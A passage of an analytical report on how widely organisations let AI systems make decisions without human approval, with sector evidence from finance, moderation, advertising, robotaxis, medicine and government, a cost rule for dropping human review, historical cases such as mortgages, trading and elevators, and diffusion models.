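Neither figure measures the share of decisions that AI makes alone. A model that blocks suspicious card payments may screen millions of purchases a day, while a tool that sorts job applications may run twice a year, but each counts as one use case. A third of the firms in 2024 used AI to detect fraud. If even a few of those systems block payments automatically, the share of decisions that AI makes alone could be far above 2%.

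The 2026 survey also found more delegation than its headline suggests. A firm could report several kinds of agent, so the percentages overlap.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | No |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Yes, if nobody approves each action |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% | Yes, for the other actions |
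| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | Yes |

An agent that acts within fixed rules is like the bank's system that lends to anyone above a set credit score. Close to half of the firms may therefore have delegated some decisions to agents.

The difference in definitions probably also explains a much higher estimate. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. That is 58% of all financial firms, which is far above the regulators' 2% but fairly close to their 46%.

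UK firms have mostly handed minor decisions to agents. DIGIT reports that agents for office productivity and coding were the most common. It also found that 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within 12 months. No more than 9% of the 105 firms, or about nine, used or planned to use agents in that period to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

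Large investment firms elsewhere are just as cautious about trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. This presumably does not apply to older trading programs, which have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one. By contrast, in Anthropic's sample of its customers' tool calls, agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest scores, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

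The UK surveys probably describe the more advanced part of the industry, so delegation is likely to be rarer across UK finance as a whole than among the 105 firms. Participation in 2026 was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and 86% of participating firms used AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites the equivalent figure from the 2024 survey, 75%, and calls it significantly higher than the average across the economy. Some of that difference may be due to who replied, since firms that use little AI have little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

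Regulators nevertheless expect financial firms to let AI act without approval more often. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, from July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In November, the Bank of England warned that autonomous systems could amplify market swings if many of them react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). UK firms' plans suggest that trades by their AI agents will not have this effect within the next year.

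*An eye on AI in financial services*, Burges Salmon's account of a global survey, suggests that AI systems may first act without a person's approval on narrow, repetitive tasks. Around 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage, and the law firm thinks most of these were probably financial technology companies with products for such tasks. These products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in, so a firm can let them act alone without trusting them with anything else.

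### Content moderation

Social media platforms have gone much further. When a platform removes a post or restricts an account in the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms, except the smallest, must also submit these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each statement records whether the platform found the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated.

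*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months soon after the database opened. Platforms detected and decided most cases automatically, but their use of automation varied widely, and X reported none. The platforms fill in the forms themselves, so some of the differences may reflect how they interpret the categories. In August 2025, while planning to cut moderators' jobs in London, TikTok said that automation identified and took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules.

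Even these high shares leave out most decisions, because the database covers restrictions but not posts that stay up. Suppose a system screens a million posts and removes 8,500, human moderators remove another 1,500, and nobody looks at the rest. Automation accounts for 85% of removals, but the system also left 990,000 posts up, so it made 99.85% of all decisions without anyone's approval.

A user can have a removal reversed by complaining to the platform, and the Act does not let the platform settle complaints by automated means alone, so people still make the final decision when users contest a removal. But a post that the system wrongly removes stays down if its author doesn't complain, and news may be out of date by the time a moderator restores it.

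### Advertising

In online advertising, software bids on advertisers' behalf for space on a web page as the page loads. The auction ends in a fraction of a second, so a person cannot approve each decision. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as sales, and the system chooses who sees which advertisement and how much to pay.

The newer tools also make choices that marketing staff used to make, such as which audience to target and which version of an advertisement to show. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that advertisers were spending more than $60 billion a year through the company's fully AI-powered tools. That is roughly 30% of Meta's advertising revenue, which was about $50 billion that quarter, or $200 billion at an annual rate. Few other delegation figures are measured in money. But Meta has an interest in reporting a high number, and advertisers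 may still have approved the pictures and text.

An advertiser can stop a campaign but usually cannot recover the money already spent. Because each ad placement typically costs a few cents or less, a mistake matters only if the system repeats it many times, and by then the mistake should show up in the sales figures.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi makes every decision to brake, turn or change lanes without a person's approval. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest such service in the United States, gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's staff can advise a car in an ambiguous situation, but nobody steers it remotely through ordinary traffic.

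Waymo's cars make almost all the driving decisions on each ride, but they account for a tiny share of all driving. They had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total over its whole history is less than 0.01% of one year's driving. A forecaster could therefore accurately report that AI makes nearly all driving decisions or almost none, depending on whether they measure single rides or all driving.

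The rides also show that delegation can be reversed. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, days after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. The state imposed the ban even though, by the company's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

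Diffusion curves usually rise or level off because households rarely give up something like a refrigerator once they have bought it. Delegation that depends on a regulator's permission can fall overnight, so a forecaster who fits such a curve to Waymo's rides would miss that risk.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine has one clear but very narrow case. In January 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, that lets an AI system renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The trial, for which Utah relaxed its usual rules, covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

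Under the agreement, doctors were to check the first 250 renewals for each class of medicine before the system could issue later ones alone. This is cautious, but 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. If the system made a harmful mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing no such mistake in 250 would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%.

The AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah decides only whether a patient should continue taking a medicine that a doctor chose. A doctor or pharmacist can stop a renewal, but can't undo the effects of pills the patient has already taken. The announcement covers what the system may do, but doesn't give the share of Utah's renewals that it handles. Agents seem to have little freedom elsewhere in medicine. In Anthropic's sample, agents that retrieved patients' records for users scored 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, less than half the score of agents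 that traded cryptocurrency.

### Software that manages workers

Employers use software to schedule shifts, assign tasks, track working speed and rate performance. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

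The American and European rates are far above the 39.7% of US information firms that reported using AI to the Census Bureau, mainly because the OECD's definition includes software that uses no AI and tools that only partly automate a manager's task. For example, it covers both a program that records when warehouse staff arrive and one that assigns each of them the next parcel. Recording arrivals involves no decision, but a firm that uses a program to assign parcels delegates a decision to it if workers must follow its instructions at once.

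More than a quarter of the managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a wrong decision, and a similar share said they could not easily follow the tool's reasoning. A manager who cannot follow the reasoning may approve a recommendation without being able to judge it. So even if these firms rarely let software decide without a manager's approval, the managers may have little real control. A worker can ask a manager to change a shift or a rating, but this will do little good if the manager trusts the software more.

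### Government

The evidence for public administration comes from individual systems. Canada's immigration department has delegated part of the decision on visitor visas to software. The software sorts applications and, in straightforward cases, can decide that the applicant meets the eligibility requirements, which cover things like money and the purpose of the visit. An officer still checks for security risks and criminal records before issuing the visa, and the department does not let the software refuse anyone.

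The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, began a similar experiment in January 2026. Under its WISeR programme, companies in six states use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails to meet the rules, but this requirement does not cover approvals, so the software could approve requests alone.

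Both governments allow only people to make unfavourable decisions. This protects applicants from an unexplained refusal by a machine, but wrong approvals attract few complaints, because nobody appeals against a visa or treatment they wanted. Officials can reverse a wrong approval only if they find it themselves. As in Utah, the rules specify which decisions the systems may make, but they do not show how many the systems make.

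### Use and delegation compared

The table lists rates of AI use among US firms alongside the evidence on delegation. The rates come from Census figures for the end of 2025 and spring 2026. Several rows cover only part of a sector. For example, content moderation is part of the information sector, and advertising agencies are part of professional services.

| Field | AI use in its sector | What takes effect without approval | How common it is |
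|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 39.7%, highest | Edits and commands by coding agents | About 20% of new users' Claude Code sessions, over 40% of the most experienced users' |
| Content moderation | 39.7%, highest | Removal of posts | Over 85% of TikTok's removals |
| Finance | 33.9%, second | Agents' actions within set rules | Up to 46% of UK firms surveyed; 2% have agents with broad autonomy |
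| Advertising | About 33%, third | Bids, audiences and placement | Roughly 30% of Meta's advertising revenue |
| Health care | 21.9%, near the average | Renewal of some prescriptions | One scheme in one US state |
| Taxis | No comparable figure | All driving during a ride | Over 500,000 rides a week; under 0.01% of US driving |
| Government | Outside the survey | Some favourable decisions | Unknown |

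The two orderings agree that the information sector is at the top, with the most AI use and some of the most extensive delegation, and that health care is behind. But the agreement on the information sector is partly an accident of classification, because the sector groups together jobs with different levels of delegation. Its rate of AI use could not have predicted those differences. Programmers and content moderators both work in the sector, sometimes for the same company, yet platforms remove most offending posts automatically, while Google still has a person involved in most code changes.

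Finance has the clearest gap between AI use and delegation. It ranks second among US sectors by use, and 80% of the UK firms in the full survey had agents, but almost none expected those agents to trade or make payments soon. Law, accounting and consulting probably have a similar gap. They belong to professional services, which uses AI heavily, but the only substantial delegation found for this report in that sector is in advertising, where software chooses the ad placements instead of agency staff.

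Driverless taxis are one of the most complete examples of delegation to AI, but a forecaster who looked only among the heaviest users of generative AI would have missed them. A taxi firm can run driverless cars without first having staff who write reports with a chatbot, and Waymo built its service as a technology company, outside the existing taxi trade.

The evidence is too uneven to rank sectors precisely by how much they delegate, and it is biased towards companies that publish impressive figures. It does suggest that the kind of decision matters more than the sector. Most widely delegated decisions are small and frequent, and someone can correct mistakes or absorb the loss. Driving is the main exception, because a single mistake can kill, and regulators control where the cars may go. An indicator built from sector averages would combine a bank's fraud checks with its largest trades,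 so the average could rise solely because the bank had delegated more of its fraud checks.

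## Why are some decisions handed over decades before others?

Organisations mostly delegate decisions that are small, frequent and easy to correct, and a simple comparison of costs explains much of this pattern. Reviewing an AI system's decisions takes staff time and catches only some of the errors. An organisation that cares only about cost will therefore stop reviewing a type of decision when

c > d × e × L

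Here c is the cost of reviewing one decision, e is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and L is the average loss from an error that takes effect. The right-hand side is the average loss that one review prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $2, the system is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of the errors. If each error costs $100, a review prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 = $0.50, so the organisation saves $1.50 per decision by dropping reviews. If each error costs $20,000, a review prevents an average loss of $100 and remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.02%.

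Other changes can make reviewing the $20,000 decision cost more than it saves. Each row of the table changes one of the invented numbers and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Average loss that one review prevents | Is it worth $2 to the organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | Yes |
| The error rate falls to 0.01% | $1 | No |
| The organisation can undo any error for $300 | $1.50 | No |
| Customers bear 99% of each loss | $1 | No |
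| The reviewer hardly looks and catches 0.5% of errors | $1 | No |

### What moves the numbers

Reviewing a decision takes up staff time, and the delay can also do harm. If a customer gives up on a purchase while a clerk checks the payment, the shop loses the sale as well as the clerk's time. Driverless taxis are an extreme case. Nobody could approve a decision to brake before the car had to stop, so people can only choose whether to let the car drive at all.

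Volume matters because an automated system costs a lot to build and little to run. If a system costs $1 million to build and saves $1.50 per decision, it pays for itself after about 670,000 decisions. A card company might make that many in a day, while a small hospital might never reach that number. The rule leaves volume out because doubling the number of decisions doubles both the cost of review and the benefit.

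An organisation that makes many decisions also finds out sooner how often its system is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.02%, it would have to observe about 15,000 decisions in a row without an error. A clinic that makes 15 such decisions a day would need almost three years. This also depends on someone noticing the errors. Health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and patients appealed against fewer than 0.2% of the denials, according to figures from the health research group KFF that a state senator cited in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). With fewer than 100,000 appeals, an insurer could wrongly deny many claims without finding out.

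Digital records make delegation cheaper, since somebody has to type in a paper file before software can act on it. Liability determines how much of L the organisation bears. An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment may even save money while the patient suffers the harm, so the rule predicts that insurers will delegate refusals sooner than their patients would like. Competition makes delay more expensive, because customers can leave for a faster rival.

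### What the rule leaves out

People may object to a machine's decision even if it is as accurate as a person's. A defendant may accept a prison sentence from a judge but not from software, and the rule does not account for this kind of legitimacy. Professions also control who may make certain decisions, through licences and influence on legislation, and they may do this to protect their own work as well as the public.

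The rule also implies that organisations will drop a useless review, but they often have reasons to keep it. An employee's signature can satisfy a regulator or shift the blame to that employee, even if they approve everything without looking.

Organisations rarely publish all four quantities, so analysts can easily choose values afterwards that fit whatever happened. Past cases can therefore show whether the rule identifies the right reasons, but not whether its calculations are correct.

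### Credit scoring and mortgages

Lenders have used statistical scores to judge borrowers for almost 70 years. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), large retail stores and finance companies began using them in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers had followed. Scoring reached home mortgages in the 1990s and spread to loans for small businesses.

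Large business loans did not follow. In 2007, the Federal Reserve still considered human judgement the only practical approach to multimillion-dollar loans, because each one tends to be unusual and complex. Lenders also make too few of them to build a scoring model. A traditional rule of thumb is that a model needs data on at least 1,500 defaults. If 2% of borrowers default, a lender needs records of 75,000 loans, which would take 375 years to collect at 200 loans a year.

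Mortgages fall between store credit and large business loans, and lenders delegated the easy cases first. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen write that developers first tried to make AI systems copy human underwriters, the staff who judge whether a loan is too risky. The systems did poorly on marginal applications, where underwriters relied on experience to decide whether, for example, a large deposit made up for heavy debts.

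In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, publicly released automated underwriting systems. Freddie Mac's system used statistics on how past loans had turned out. It rated most applications either "accept" or "caution", and a person had to underwrite any loan marked "caution" before it could go ahead (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*).

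Lenders were slow to adopt the two systems, and less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either of them in the first half of 1997. Freddie Mac claimed that its system cut closing costs by $300 to $650 per loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that an approval cost about $400 in late 1995, not counting training and equipment. Use rose sharply in 1998, when a wave of homeowners refinanced their mortgages. In earlier booms, the cost of human review had jumped because lenders needed to hire many underwriters quickly, so the rule correctly predicts the rise in use.

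It is harder to say how far delegation went. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac expected that by 1999 their systems would handle 80% to 85% of the loans they bought. Reported use levelled off at around 60% from 2001, partly because the companies let some large lenders use other systems. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) estimates that about two-thirds of all US home mortgages went through some automated system by 2002. In 2023, Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems alone handled about the same share. The counts cover different systems, but give little sign that automation quickly took over the remaining third. They also include loans that a system passed to a person, so fewer than two-thirds of the decisions were delegated.

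Lower liability probably helped persuade lenders to do without the underwriter. When Freddie Mac's system accepted a loan, this signalled that the loan met the company's standards for buying it, so a lender that sold the loan could expect to bear less of the loss if the borrower defaulted.

Automation also changed which loans lenders made. Manual guidelines typically limited a borrower's debt payments to 36% of income, while Freddie Mac's system accepted some borrowers at up to 72%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the system increased lending relative to income and raised house prices, and that shared systems made prices in different places move more closely together. The review-cost rule does not account for this effect because it treats each error as separate. If hundreds of lenders use the same system, a mistake in its standards can affect all of them at once, and an underwriter who checks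 one loan at a time is unlikely to notice it.

Automated underwriting soon spread to mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Inside Mortgage Finance reports that 29.9% of these loans were underwritten automatically in 2000 and that officials expected 40% the following year. Lenders had extended the method from store credit to cards to mortgages, each time to another kind of loan with plentiful records and a clear outcome. This took about 40 years within a single industry, which suggests that the timing of delegation elsewhere will be hard to predict.

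### Share trading

An investment fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares could once have asked a broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange to buy them gradually, so the price didn't rise too much. Algorithms took over much of this work. The fund manager still chose to buy IBM, but the software chose the timing and size of each order, without a person approving it. By the late 2000s, algorithms accounted for about a third of US trading volume, up from almost nothing a decade earlier.

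Nobody reviews these orders because the price may change before a person can read one. But the NYSE kept people on its floor for years after rivals had automated, and expanded automatic trading under pressure from regulators and competitors. In April 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, adopted a rule that normally required traders to take the best available price. They could ignore a better price on a "slow" market such as the NYSE floor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NYSE Wins Approval for Wider Use of Automated Trading Systems*. The commission approved the exchange's plan for a "Hybrid Market", with far more automatic trading, on 22 March 2006.

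Even though the exchange automated, its share of trading fell from 80% at the start of 2003 to 25% at the end of 2009, excluding its own electronic exchange. The trading writer Brandon Rowley cites these figures from a study commissioned by Knight Capital, an electronic trading firm.

The floor staff seem to have been useful. When each stock moved to the hybrid system, the floor's share of NYSE volume fell from 15% to 11% within about two months, and trading costs rose. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They fell less on the NYSE, where people could step in, than on other exchanges, where some established companies briefly traded at a penny a share. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010) quotes a floor manager who made the comparison with airliners, which still have a pilot. One crash is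 limited evidence, but it suggests that a reviewer who adds little on most days may prevent a very large loss on a rare one. An organisation that estimates L from ordinary days will drop the reviewer too early.

According to an account in Markets Media from the NYSE's side, London's trading floor closed soon after the market there went electronic in 1986, and every other major stock exchange except the NYSE also closed its floor. Exchanges had a strong reason to follow one another because investors can immediately send their orders to a faster one. Hospitals face much less of this pressure because patients can't change hospitals in the middle of an operation. Even in finance, where small orders have been delegated, several of the biggest investment firms still refuse to let AI make the larger decision of what to buy.

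### Automatic elevators

Elevators show how long people can keep doing a job after a machine becomes able to do it. Private houses and small apartment buildings had elevators without operators around the turn of the 20th century, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. These elevators were little use in a busy office building because they answered one call at a time and passengers had to open and close the doors themselves.

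In 1925, engineers at Otis, the elevator manufacturer, completed an automatic system that collected several passengers on one trip. Gray, the historian who wrote the Elevator World series, cites a 1927 Otis estimate that running two elevators day and night required four operators, at about $4,000 a year, so apartment owners had good reason to buy the automatic system. Some busier buildings had a switch that let an operator drive during rush hours and passengers press the buttons at other times. Their owners could delegate a decision to the machine at 3 p.m. and return it to an operator at 5 p.m., when a delay would have inconvenienced many more people.

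The number of operators nevertheless kept rising. The Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* includes these counts for the United States:

| Year | Elevator operators |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

Gizmodo treats a 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators as the turning point. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes, which showed owners how expensive it was to depend on operators. But the country had more operators in 1950 than in 1940, so if the strike caused their decline, it did so slowly. Better technology was probably also necessary. According to an undated report in Time's *Goods & Services*, Otis said its electronic system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost 2.5% more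 to install than ordinary elevators.

Even then, some owners paid for both the machine and the person. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 magazine report that operators would run automatic elevators in large new buildings until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. The manufacturer Westinghouse added a recorded voice to reassure them. The review-cost rule cannot explain why owners kept these operators, who were there to calm passengers and corrected few errors. Operators also made passengers feel safe from one another. A 1963 newspaper report on Realtime 1960s mentions young women who refused to enter an empty automatic car. It also includes a union leader's estimate that the number of operators in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000.

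A forecaster in 1926 who expected office buildings to follow apartment buildings in adopting automatic elevators would have been right, but about 25 years early. A forecast that other jobs would disappear as elevator operators did would have been less accurate. The economist James Bessen examined 271 occupations from the 1950 census and found that by 2010 only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation, Charter reports. In many of the other occupations, machines took over some tasks and people kept doing the rest.

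### Medical diagnosis

Medicine had a capable AI system before most banks automated mortgages. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own doctors. Hospitals never used it in routine care. Doctors had to type in the patient's details, and it was unclear who would be responsible if the advice was wrong. MYCIN had a low error rate (e), but a missed infection could still kill, and a doctor was already at the bedside to check the recommendation.

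The first AI system that US regulators allowed to detect a disease on its own worked where no specialist was present. On 11 April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. No specialist has to review the result, so a family doctor's practice can use it (Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018). An FDA official quoted by Clinical Lab Products said that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Without the machine, these people would often have had no eye examination.

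The design also limits the harm from an error. If the photographs are clear enough, the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician. It doesn't choose a treatment. A specialist will discover a false alarm, and the next test may catch a missed case, although the patient's sight could suffer in the meantime. The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients, conducted at ten primary care sites according to University of Iowa Research Park (2018).

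The FDA later cleared rival systems for the same eye disease, but most diagnosis was not handed over to software. Utah's scheme for renewing prescriptions, which began eight years after the first clearance, is similar in that the software answers a narrow question and a doctor makes the related decisions. Both cases suggest looking for delegation in medicine where doctors are scarce and a later check is likely.

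### Legal limits

A law can require human review however much it costs. For example, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a specific law permits, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, they can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

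Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to grant or refuse a loan. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 just because a clerk gives the final approval.

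The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess borrowers or job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee and override them. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a bank could comply and still delegate. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for many uses and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until the duties apply, they can't explain low delegation in Europe, although some firms may be holding back in preparation.

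California has a stricter rule for health insurers. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), which took effect in 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do so. The law does not explicitly forbid automatic approvals, but it also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which, read literally, would cover approvals too.

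The rule addresses the problem that insurers bear little of the loss from a wrongful refusal. It also protects the authority of doctors, whose representative, the California Medical Association, sponsored the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The safety argument still has merit, since patients who do not appeal have few other protections.

No law can easily make a reviewer attentive. If a review costs $2 and each error costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, the review costs more than it saves once the reviewer catches fewer than 1% of the errors. California's law requires the insurer to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. This at least makes it awkward for that professional to refuse hundreds of requests without reading them.

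### Which conditions late sectors can come to share

Error rates are the factor most likely to improve across industries, because developers sell the same AI models to many of them. A hospital can buy a better model as easily as a software company can, although the hospital will take longer to find out how well the model performs on its own patients. Digital records can also spread, though creating them costs money. As late as the 1960s, even the largest American credit bureaus covered only a few cities. By 2007, the three national bureaus each held records on about 225 million people.

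Competition can suddenly push a late-adopting sector to delegate decisions. If one insurer pays simple claims within a minute and its customers like it, the others will have a reason to stop reviewing such claims. Liability and legal limits can also move a sector toward delegation, as a change in the law did for the NYSE, or away from it, as one did in California. Past adoption elsewhere does little to predict which way a legislature will vote.

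Some differences will persist no matter how good the models become. A surgeon cannot undo an amputation. A social worker who leaves a child with a violent parent may not learn of the mistake for years, and a company that buys another firm once a decade will never have thousands of cases from which to estimate an error rate. AI may still advise on all of these decisions, so it could become as common in these sectors as in banking while delegation stays rare.

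It is less clear whether concerns about legitimacy only delay delegation or prevent it. Passengers lost their fear of automatic elevators within a generation, but they could see for themselves that the car had stopped at the right floor. A defendant cannot check a prison sentence in the same way, and may want a judge to answer for it even if software makes fewer mistakes.

A forecaster will therefore do better by comparing decisions than by comparing sectors. Like a supermarket's orders for soap, a hospital's orders for bandages are frequent, cheap and easy to correct. Retail could therefore be a reasonable guide to when hospitals will delegate those orders, but it is no guide to when they will let software decide whom to operate on.

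## What does diffusion research say about predicting late adopters from early ones?

In an imitation model of diffusion, adopters influence or inform others. A hospital might let software order its bandages because other organisations have done so without trouble, in which case early sectors help cause later adoption. In a threshold model, the hospital adopts the software once it is cheap and accurate enough to pay off there, whatever anyone else does. Early adoption then shows only that the benefits now exceed the costs for some adopters. Both models produce nearly the same diffusion curve, so it is hard for forecasters to tell from the curve which one applies.

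### Hybrid corn in Iowa and Alabama

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the best-known economic study of diffusion, studies how American farmers adopted corn bred by crossing selected lines of the plant. They began to plant it widely in the 1930s. Griliches fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to hybrid corn's share of corn land in each state or farming district. This reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when the curve started, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off.

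Griliches (1960) found in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that the start, speed and eventual extent of hybrid corn adoption varied widely across the US. Hybrids reached 10% of corn land in parts of Iowa in 1936, but not until after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. Iowa's farmers also went from 10% to 90% faster than Alabama's. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt. Griliches expected them to level off at 70% to 80% in the South, and they had already levelled off at 30% to 60% in western Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable.

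A forecaster using only Iowa's adoption curve would have correctly predicted an S-shaped curve in Alabama, but would have overestimated how fast adoption would rise and where it would level off. The order in which places adopted was easier to predict. Seed companies went first to districts where corn took up the most farmland, because they could sell the most seed there. The rank correlation between how much farmland corn took up and when seed companies arrived was about 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where public research on hybrids had started late.

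Breeders had to develop separate corn hybrids for different climates, which is one reason the South adopted them so late. Since AI developers sell the same models to many industries, this cause of delay should be weaker for AI.

Almost no Iowa farmers planted all their corn land with hybrid seed the first time they used it, so the share of farmers who had tried it was well above the share of corn land planted with it. For the same reason, the share of firms that delegate any decisions to AI will probably be higher than the share of decisions they delegate.

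### Imitation among firms and consumers

Griliches explained the speed of adoption mainly by how much farmers stood to gain, but imitation can produce the same logistic curve. If non-adopters learn about a technology by meeting adopters, it spreads slowly at first because there are few adopters to meet, fastest in the middle, and slowly at the end because there are few non-adopters left.

Edwin Mansfield applied this idea to firms in 1961. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* describes his study of how 12 innovations spread among major firms in four industries. Mansfield assumed that the proportion of remaining firms that adopt in a given period depends on how many have already adopted, how profitable the innovation is and how much it costs to install. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. Profitability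 and cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in speed, though 12 innovations is a small sample. Mansfield later studied how long firms took to adopt an innovation fully. Of 30 railways, more than 70% took over eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives.

The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised names for early and late adopters in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The first 2.5% to adopt are innovators, followed by early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). Rogers obtained these percentages by dividing a bell curve of adoption dates at fixed distances from the average, so they apply to every innovation by definition. Nobody can therefore confidently assign an organisation to a category until they know how many organisations will eventually adopt. If only 30% of hospitals ever delegate a decision, the first 2.5%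 of all hospitals to do so will make up about 8% of eventual adopters, so most of those hospitals will be early adopters, not innovators.

The standard forecasting model comes from marketing. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed that

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. Dividing f(t) by 1 − F(t), the share still to adopt, gives the chance that an eventual adopter who has not yet adopted will do so at time t. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that chance that does not depend on earlier adopters, such as the effect of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much the chance rises as others adopt.

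Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.5 a year. Adoption starts at 1% of the eventual total a year. Once 40% have adopted, each remaining candidate adopts at a rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 21% a year. Since 60% remain, new adopters amount to 12.6% of the eventual total a year. At 90%, the rate for each candidate has risen to 46%, but only 10% remain, so new adopters fall to 4.6% of the total a year. The curve would be logistic if p were zero, and it would need some initial adopters to start it. If q were zero, adoption would be fastest at the beginning, so the curve would have no S-shape.

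Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. But this does not prove that consumers imitate one another. A high q means only that adoption speeds up as more people adopt, which could happen because the product is getting cheaper.

### Thresholds that look like imitation

*Models of Technology Diffusion* (Geroski, 1999) contrasts the imitation model, in which a lack of information holds adoption back, with its main alternative, the threshold model. Firms in the threshold model have different goals and abilities, so they want to adopt at different times. As the technology's price falls or its quality improves, it meets the thresholds of one group after another. If most firms have thresholds near the average and few have very low or very high ones, adoption follows an S-shaped curve.

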